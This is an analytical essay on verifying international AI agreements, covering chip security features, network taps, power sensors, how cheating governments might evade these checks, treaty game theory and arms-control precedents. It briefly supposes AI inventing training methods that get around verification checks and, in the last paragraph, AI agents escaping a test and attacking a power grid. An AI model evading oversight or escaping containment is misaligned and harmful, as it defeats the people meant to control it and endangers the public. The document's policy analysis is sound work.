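*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for checking how countries use their chips. Inspectors would need to establish that developers did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. A cheat will pick whichever of these checks is easiest to evade. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheat would build the data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the violation.

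Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, any one of them could do the whole job.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data each chip used | Chips with flawed or disabled features |
| Network taps | What data chips sent one another | Traffic that is encrypted or out of the taps' reach |
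| Sensors for power, heat and so on | Roughly how much work the chips did | Small amounts of undeclared work |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know and choose to report | Projects run by a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence the other side did not offer | Projects with very good security |

The security features in chips could reveal the most. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a record of everything it ran, and nobody could forge the signature without a secret key stored in the chip. But hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features on its own and AMD's chips. Manufacturers usually cannot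 repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors are separate devices, simple enough for both governments to examine, and engineers could attach some versions to existing chips. Suppose a company declares that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions. Inspectors repeat a random sample of that work on chips they trust and check that the answers match. They then estimate how much power all the declared work should have used. If that is only 70% of the power the chips drew, the company has to account for the rest. The estimate has a margin of error, so undeclared work that used a few per cent of the power could go unnoticed. Taps would help narrow that margin, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require new hardware.

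These devices cannot monitor a data centre that nobody has told the inspectors about. The chip register might reveal it, or someone who worked on the project might. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they leave out builders and suppliers. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff read in confidence what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and earn rewards for exposing violations. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centres without anyone's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies.

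Getting around one layer of detection can expose a cheating government to another. A government that wanted to sabotage the chips' security features would need help from engineers, who might talk. If it built a data centre under the sea to hide it from satellites, it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do so.

If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). But a project that needed only twenty trusted people would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at the same time. Small teams like this will become more practical as AI takes over more of the engineering.

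### What inspectors could use now

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for many kinds of rule. Most of the other mechanisms in their survey need years of development.

One of the more promising methods is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Running a trained model needs little communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s. Pretraining needs much more, because chips constantly share updates to the model's weights. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a 10-gigabyte update would take 28 hours, and a run with a thousand updates would take more than three years.

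Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably impose such limits with minor changes to existing technology. But reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so it needs much less communication. The same post concludes that today's prototypes for checking inference might hardly slow reinforcement learning.

Other tools would take longer. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put it within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This method fails if a cheat can extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

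They consider training AI systems to refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but it may be as hard as alignment itself for much more capable systems.

The shortage of finished verification tools affects what kind of agreement is possible. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen to run approved models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) points out that checking whether training stays within agreed limits is even harder than checking that no training takes place. On that view, inspectors could verify a halt sooner than they could verify pacing, which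 lets training continue within limits.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and someone has 10,000 hidden chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, which is normal because chips are often idle until data arrives. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days, so inspectors would have more than nine months to detect it.

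If better algorithms cut the necessary compute to a third, the same chips get the same result in about 96 days. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling at about that rate each year. If the trend continued:

| Years after the agreement | FLOP for the same capability | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 10,000 |
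| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 1,111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 370 |

Honest developers would also get increasingly capable models from the same 10²⁶ FLOP, so to keep capabilities from rising, governments would have to cut the limit each year to a third of the previous year's. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but by the third year in the table, a cheater needs only 370, which would cost about $11 million at $30,000 each.

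The threefold rate would probably slow if an agreement stopped most research on algorithms, and could speed up if AI took over that research. Twice the usual progress in a year would mean a ninefold fall instead of a threefold one. Chips are also getting faster and more numerous. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent any particular capability forever. Verification could still let governments understand the most advanced systems and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on making chips and on large experiments would buy more time, but with major drawbacks.

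### What would be hardest to catch

Some violations would leave much less evidence than a large training run. In rough order, from easiest to hardest to detect:

1. *Using existing chips to run AI researchers.* A company could run thousands of AI researchers on declared chips with a permitted model. Power readings would hardly distinguish this from serving customers, since both are inference. Inspectors inside the company would have a better chance, because they could examine the largest jobs and ask what each was for.
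2. *Small or scattered training.* Several sites with a few thousand chips each could share one run, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Detection here depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.
3. *Theft of trained models.* A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive that a person can carry in a pocket. The original stays where it was, so nothing is visibly missing. Strict limits on outgoing data would help, since two terabytes would take about 230 days to leave at 100 kilobytes a second. Thieves would still need chips to run the model.
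4. *Research ideas.* A researcher can remember a better training method and explain it to someone in an afternoon. Inspectors could restrict the large experiments needed to test ideas, but they could not stop people from thinking of them. One good idea might save a cheat as much compute as a year of ordinary progress.

If companies refused to let inspectors in, AI research on declared chips would become one of the hardest violations to detect, because from outside it would look like ordinary business.

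### Secrets

A model's weights and training code are worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who could copy them could use the inspection for espionage. Governments worried about inspectors during the Cold War too. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963 differed only on the number of on-site inspections each year.

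Many researchers want inspectors to be able to check a claim without seeing the material behind it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing anyone's secrets. For example, the two governments could build a small computing cluster in a sealed room to check claims. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the walls, cables and door, so large amounts of data could go in but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out.

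*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would record fingerprints, or hashes, of a data centre's traffic instead of the traffic itself. Inspectors could later use the hashes to confirm that a company has not altered its records, but the hashes would not reveal what the records contain. The design uses passive splitters that copy the light in optical cables, so neither government has to trust a processor that the other built. The two governments would jointly generate any random numbers the device needs.

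These devices could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs and physically scan the finished devices for additions. The researchers are more cautious about chips that stop working without an inspector's permission, because a rival could use this feature to shut down a country's AI. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger.

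### Is verification good enough?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the boldest argument that cheating could be detected. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading companies in each other's countries, with permission to read messages, code and records of computer use. This goes well beyond Amodei's embedded evaluators, since the inspectors would answer to a rival government. Most of the companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so they would not need to build a new monitoring system. AI agents could search these records for signs of banned work and pass anything suspicious to people.

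To find secret projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres. They would also check satellite images and electricity use. Companies would lose many of their secrets, but according to the article, spies, hackers and departing employees already take a lot of them.

This is convincing for known companies. A leading developer could hardly hide a months-long training run from inspectors who can read its internal messages. The argument about secrets is weaker. Spies do steal information, but it takes effort and they miss things, while inspectors would get nearly everything. Inspectors would also learn about a company's security, which could make its models easier to steal.

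Sceptics worry more about the places inspectors would not visit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error in past intelligence estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, at up to 15%. Its writer expects chips to be easier to count but doubts that anyone could tell if China had moved 5% of its compute to secret sites. The AI Futures Project was more hopeful, putting the share of existing chips that could not be traced at only 1.5%.

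Either figure leaves a lot of chips. If a country had 5 million chips like those in the example above, 5% would be 250,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. Even 1.5% would be 75,000, enough for the same run in 39 days. Chip counts alone cannot rule out a serious violation. The country would still have to gather the chips, power them, staff the project and keep everyone involved quiet. Detection would depend on intelligence agencies noticing this activity or whistleblowers reporting it.

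Cheating also becomes easier to hide over time, because algorithms improve, projects need fewer people, and AI might invent training methods that get around the checks. According to the sceptical post, its strictest measures would probably slow training by at least a year, but that prediction doesn't cover an agreement that begins when AI is already doing research very quickly.

Verification looks good enough for an agreement that lasts a few years and covers known companies, provided both governments accept intrusive inspections. It does not yet look good enough for a halt lasting decades, unless governments also control chip production and keep lowering the limits. Whether imperfect detection would deter cheating depends on what the cheater expects to gain and what would happen if it were caught.

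### Tests that could settle it

The sceptical post names three measures and expects any one of them to make secret training impractical with current algorithms:

- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the computing a data centre does.
- They erase its memory every few minutes, so that a secret model cannot build up there.
- They repeat samples of its output accurately enough that less than 0.01% could carry hidden data.

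Prototypes had not reached these levels when the post appeared. Chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors could not verify about 1% of output, 100 times the acceptable share. Memory wiping is also far from ready. In an early trial by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A possible remedy is to keep bulk storage outside the racks. The post's writer later became more optimistic and expected prototypes of some of these measures within months.

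Engineers began building such systems in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so its findings should be more informative than a demonstration by a system's designers.

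Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers in this small field mostly agreed on a minimum system, in which companies declare their work and inspectors check it with add-on devices and a sealed cluster. Trying the fingerprinting device should cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published in November by American, Chinese and other researchers, says that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

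A rack is still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. In a more decisive test, a skilled team would control a large working data centre for several months and try to train a forbidden model there, while inspectors who knew nothing of its plans tried to catch it. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if the inspectors succeeded repeatedly and raised few false alarms when the team did nothing wrong.

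Two exercises could test whether anyone could find a hidden site, which equipment tests would not show. A government could keep a sealed list of every AI chip in its country and ask another government to estimate the total from sales records, satellite images and its own intelligence. A company could authorise twenty employees to run a harmless secret project and see how long it took inspectors to hear about it. Britain and Australia, whose AI institutes already work together, could try both without waiting for the United States and China.

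## What made past agreements hold or fail

A country that might be caught will still cheat if the gain is large enough and the punishment small enough. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, gives a rough idea of how much patience, detection and punishment an agreement needs. Past treaties show how often governments have met those requirements.

### How the future discourages cheating

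Critics who expect any limit on AI to collapse are usually thinking of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Suppose a country scores 5 if it cheats alone, 3 if both countries comply, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if it complies and the other cheats. If they play only once, both will cheat.

Governments deal with each other again and again, which changes the calculation. Suppose that once one side cheats, the other never holds back again. Let *w* be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good when

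*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the payoff for cheating alone were 50 instead of 5, the weight *w* would have to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96, to deter cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the weight can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be another round. A government that thought the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year anyway would have a weight of at most 0.95, so it would cheat.

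A decisive lead in AI could strain an agreement even more than a prize of 50, because the calculation assumes that the victim can retaliate in the next round. If superintelligence let a cheater escape retaliation, the cheater would keep scoring more than 3 in every round, and no amount of patience would make holding back the better choice. Slow detection also strains an agreement, but less. If cheating scored 5 a round and went unnoticed for three rounds, the weight *w* would have to be at least 0.79, because *w*³ must be at least 0.5.

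A known end date also makes an agreement harder to keep. In theory, nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides will cheat then. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, players often cooperate until shortly before the end, which suggests that an AI agreement would be weakest when both sides thought it was about to expire. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other always to cheat, neither gains by holding back alone.

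### How much detection is enough

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when inspections deter a country from breaking a treaty. Let *d* be what the country gains if it gets away with cheating and *b* the penalty if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is above

*d*/(*b* + *d*).

If breaking an agreement gains a country 2 and the penalty is 10, the chance of being caught has to be above one in six to deter cheating, assuming that a country that is caught also loses what it gained. Similarly, a transport company can deter fare dodging by checking only a few passengers' tickets if the fine is many times the fare.

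If the gain rises to 50 and the penalty stays at 10, the chance of detection has to be above 83% to deter cheating. The six layers of verification in the earlier example, with a combined 88% chance of detection, would only just be enough. Governments could raise the penalty instead, but if inspectors had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, the penalty would have to be above 117. It is hard to think of a penalty that large for a nuclear power, short of a threat that might start a war.

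False accusations make deterrence harder because countries that may be punished even when they are honest have less to lose by cheating. Suppose an honest country has a 25% chance of being falsely accused, in which case it would lose 4. With the original gain of 2 and penalty of 10, inspectors would need a 25% chance of catching real cheating to deter it, up from about 17%. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could easily make false accusations if they relied on noisy power readings.

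### When a country would rather not win alone

Both calculations assume that a country would most like to cheat while its rival holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) disputes this for superintelligence, arguing that a country that raced ahead alone might lose control of its own AI or provoke an attack. If it succeeded, the few people in charge of the project might be able to overthrow their own government. A country that took these dangers seriously would prefer mutual restraint even to winning the race.

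Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. A country does better on average by holding back if the chance *p* that the other holds back is above one in nine, because holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). That threshold depends heavily on the scores. If racing alone were worth 9 and both racing were worth 5, each country would need to be about 83% sure that the other would hold back.

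A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence may still build one. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision, even if nobody became more afraid of AI or more concerned for humanity as a whole.

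Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad losing control has to look before restraint becomes selfish. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a country faster but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone if it wins. They measure the cost of that catastrophe against the value of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Their formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched countries:

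| Situation | Cost at which each pauses if the other does | Cost at which each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything; extra speed matters a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything; extra speed matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value; extra speed matters a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold both countries race, and between the two thresholds the outcome depends on trust. In the model, the country behind would also be harder to restrain. If one country had a 90% chance of winning and the winner took everything, the leader would pause whatever its rival did once the harm from losing control was about equal to the value of a safe win. The country behind would keep racing against a paused leader until that harm reached about 3.7 times the value of a safe win.

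Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad for a country as winning would be good, so on these figures a government that believed the 15% estimate would pause whatever its rival did. No government has paused, which suggests that leaders either don't believe the estimate or think the danger applies mainly to other people's AI. The model is also tilted toward pausing, because in it a pause removes all danger and somebody still wins safely afterwards. It fits a short pause better than a halt lasting decades.

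### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with uranium mines. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and would not accept intrusive inspections or give up its veto. The UN never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

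The American and Soviet governments both understood that the bomb was dangerous, and they were the only two that mattered. The plan failed largely because of the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to build them. Chinese leaders could raise the same objection to pacing AI development in a way that preserves an American lead.

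Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, in return for help with nuclear energy and some assurance that their neighbours would not build them either. For about two decades, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. They repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Governments then gave inspectors much wider powers.

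Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear energy, missiles and nuclear tests. This is encouraging, but only a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems.

Even when cheating is detected, penalties deter it only if a country can avoid them by complying, as Iran's case shows. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed the violation, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Iran then began to break the limits.

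The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force but under strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that four weeks of talks ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third conference in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine had prevented agreement at the previous two conferences. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

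These failures matter less than they sound, because a failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty. But in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds that the same disagreements over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses remained in November. Scher and colleagues' AI agreement would be more vulnerable to such disagreements, because its council would need consensus to change the limits, which have to change often.

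### Biological and chemical weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, with tens of thousands of people working on it. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The programme's scale became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

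The deterrence formula predicts this outcome. If cheating gains a country 2 and the chance of detection is only 5%, the penalty has to be above 38, and the convention specified none. The case also gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project quickly, since a closed state kept a very large programme going for more than 15 years after the treaty. The convention remains in force without inspections. Wasil and colleagues say that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might reveal companies' secrets. AI companies have the same concern.

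The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectors, who watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. Members also get help with peaceful chemistry, and countries that stay out cannot freely buy some of the chemicals their industries use. American chemical companies supported the treaty partly because they would have lost exports if the United States had not joined.

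Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could not stop a government that was willing to be caught. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the stocks it had declared, then used chemical weapons again. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021, a light penalty for a regime fighting for its survival. Small hidden quantities have also remained a problem. Inspectors certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and the next year a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, an attack Britain blamed on Russia.

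### The missile treaty that Anthropic cited

Anthropic's loose model for slowing AI is the control of intermediate-range missiles, and the main agreement on those was the INF Treaty of 1987. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, destroying 2,692 within about three years. Each side also let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories and check what came out of the gates, which is a rough precedent for AI companies admitting inspectors from a rival country.

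The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, once the missiles were gone. Russia later developed a new cruise missile that, according to the United States, broke the treaty. The United States detected the tests and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but Russia did not change course despite years of complaints. The United States withdrew in 2019, and the treaty ended. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia.

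Detection worked better than punishment. The only strong penalty available was to abandon the treaty, which also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. An AI agreement between two superpowers would have the same weakness, and a third country could undermine it by catching up with them.

New START, a later treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, shows that disputes over other issues can damage an agreement both sides still find useful. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but each lost its best means of checking whether the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026.

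### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had described the danger in 1974 and discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes once a ban created a market for them.

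The Montreal Protocol gave governments strong reasons to join. Members would not trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch. Governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs and later to phase them out. Every member of the UN has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

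In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A ban on CFCs is unusually easy to police because anyone can measure the gases in the open air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

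The Montreal Protocol is a less encouraging precedent when it comes to what countries would have to give up. People wanted CFCs only for uses such as refrigeration, and other gases could serve those uses. More capable AI has no equally useful substitute, though better use of existing models could provide some of the benefits lost under a limit.

### A pause by scientists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, a new way of combining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. No violation of the pause came to light. The American government adopted guidelines in 1976 and made following them a condition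 of its research grants.

Few laboratories could do the work, the people asking for the pause were also giving something up, and the pause lasted less than a year. The participants could also end it by agreeing on physical barriers and weakened bacteria, without understanding every danger. The proposed conditions for ending an AI halt are much vaguer.

The pause also failed to bind the people it most needed to bind, the Soviet leaders who were then setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons. Scientists could restrain one another through reputation and grants, but these gave them little influence over a military programme that published nothing.

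### Six conditions

Judging from these cases, six conditions seem to help an agreement last: the parties share a belief in the danger, few parties are essential, cheating can be detected, defectors face serious losses, those who join benefit, and the sacrifices restraint requires are tolerable. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Agreement | Shared belief in danger | Few key parties | Detectable cheating | Costly defection | Gains for joining | Tolerable costs | Position in 2026 |
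|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly | No | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes | Partly | Mostly, since the 1990s | Partly | Yes | For most | In force, under strain |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Partly | Partly | No | No | Few | Yes | In force, no inspections |
| Recombinant-DNA pause (1974–75) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Replaced by safety rules |
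| INF Treaty (1987) | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force, all UN members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | In force, 193 members |
| AI limits | Partly | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Not yet | Depends on the limit | No agreement |

The Montreal Protocol met all six conditions and worked best. The INF Treaty met most of them when it began but stopped meeting some over time, so an agreement that suits governments today may not suit them in twenty years. Seven famous cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because several conditions tend to occur together. Countries that fear the same danger, for example, are more willing to support inspections and penalties.

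### Did countries give up only what they did not want?

Sceptics can object that successful treaties mostly banned things states could easily do without. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because the American military had little use for them. Chemical weapons work poorly against troops with masks and protective suits. Countries could replace CFCs. Governments cheated when they badly wanted what a treaty forbade, as with Soviet biological weapons and the Russian cruise missile.

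The objection explains a good deal of the record, but some countries have given up things they wanted. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under heavy American pressure. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed hundreds of modern missiles it had recently deployed, because the United States gave up missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In these cases, a threat or a concession from the United States outweighed the loss. Interests can also change. DuPont resisted controls on CFCs for years, then supported them when it saw a market for the alternatives.

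The objection is much stronger against some AI agreements than others. Governments badly want AI more capable than their rivals', so a halt lasting decades would require them to give up more than nearly any earlier treaty did. But no government wants an AI it cannot control, so a ban on letting AI develop its successors without human understanding would require them to give up less and would be closer to the agreements that worked. Defining what the ban covers would be difficult, because the same automated research that could lead to loss of control also produces the capabilities governments want.

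### Which conditions AI meets

The condition AI comes closest to meeting is having few key parties, since two countries have most of the leading developers and only a few companies make the chips. That will change as AI development requires less compute and more countries can take part.

Belief in the danger is growing, but unevenly. Roussel and colleagues point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, the government institutes that followed, and an American executive order that required safety reports. But President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. A frightening incident might change minds faster than argument. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a shared scare can push even rival powers to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly.

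Cheating is only partly detectable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore agree on the number of chips each had and still disagree about who was ahead. Baker is more hopeful about verifying rules on large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker thinks that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame.

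A country that defected today would face few consequences, because there is no agreement to break and nobody has settled on a penalty. Cutting off its supply of chips could serve as a penalty, as cutting off trade in CFCs did. So could the wider trade restrictions that some people want the United States to threaten.

No one has offered countries much for joining an AI agreement, either. Miotti's draft treaty promises to share the benefits of safe AI around the world, much as the nuclear and chemical treaties do with their technologies. An offer of chips, or of access to the best approved models, would probably attract most countries, but it would matter less to the two countries that already have them.

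How much a country gives up by restraining AI depends on the limit. Slowing development while leaving existing models in use would be easier to bear than banning new models, particularly for countries whose stock markets depend on AI.

Governments could start before they meet all six conditions. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one. Inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, the first, weaker system could be a register of large data centres or a small exchange of inspectors. But the nuclear system had decades to improve. Inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them 21 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. If superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away, as Dearnaley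 assumes, governments would not have that long.

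## Whether the United States and China will agree

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By early December their governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had accepted any limit on developing it. Trump's public statements on the subject often conflicted with each other and with what American officials were negotiating, so actions and signed documents are better evidence of what each side would accept.

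### Washington, September

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Within hours Xi, beside him at the White House, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

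The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The dispute is trivial, but it shows how easily the two governments can leave a meeting with different accounts of what they agreed.

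Neither statement limits what anyone may build, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Berkowitz could not tell which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public account of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

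A working channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel would not delay dangerous AI or speed up alignment research.

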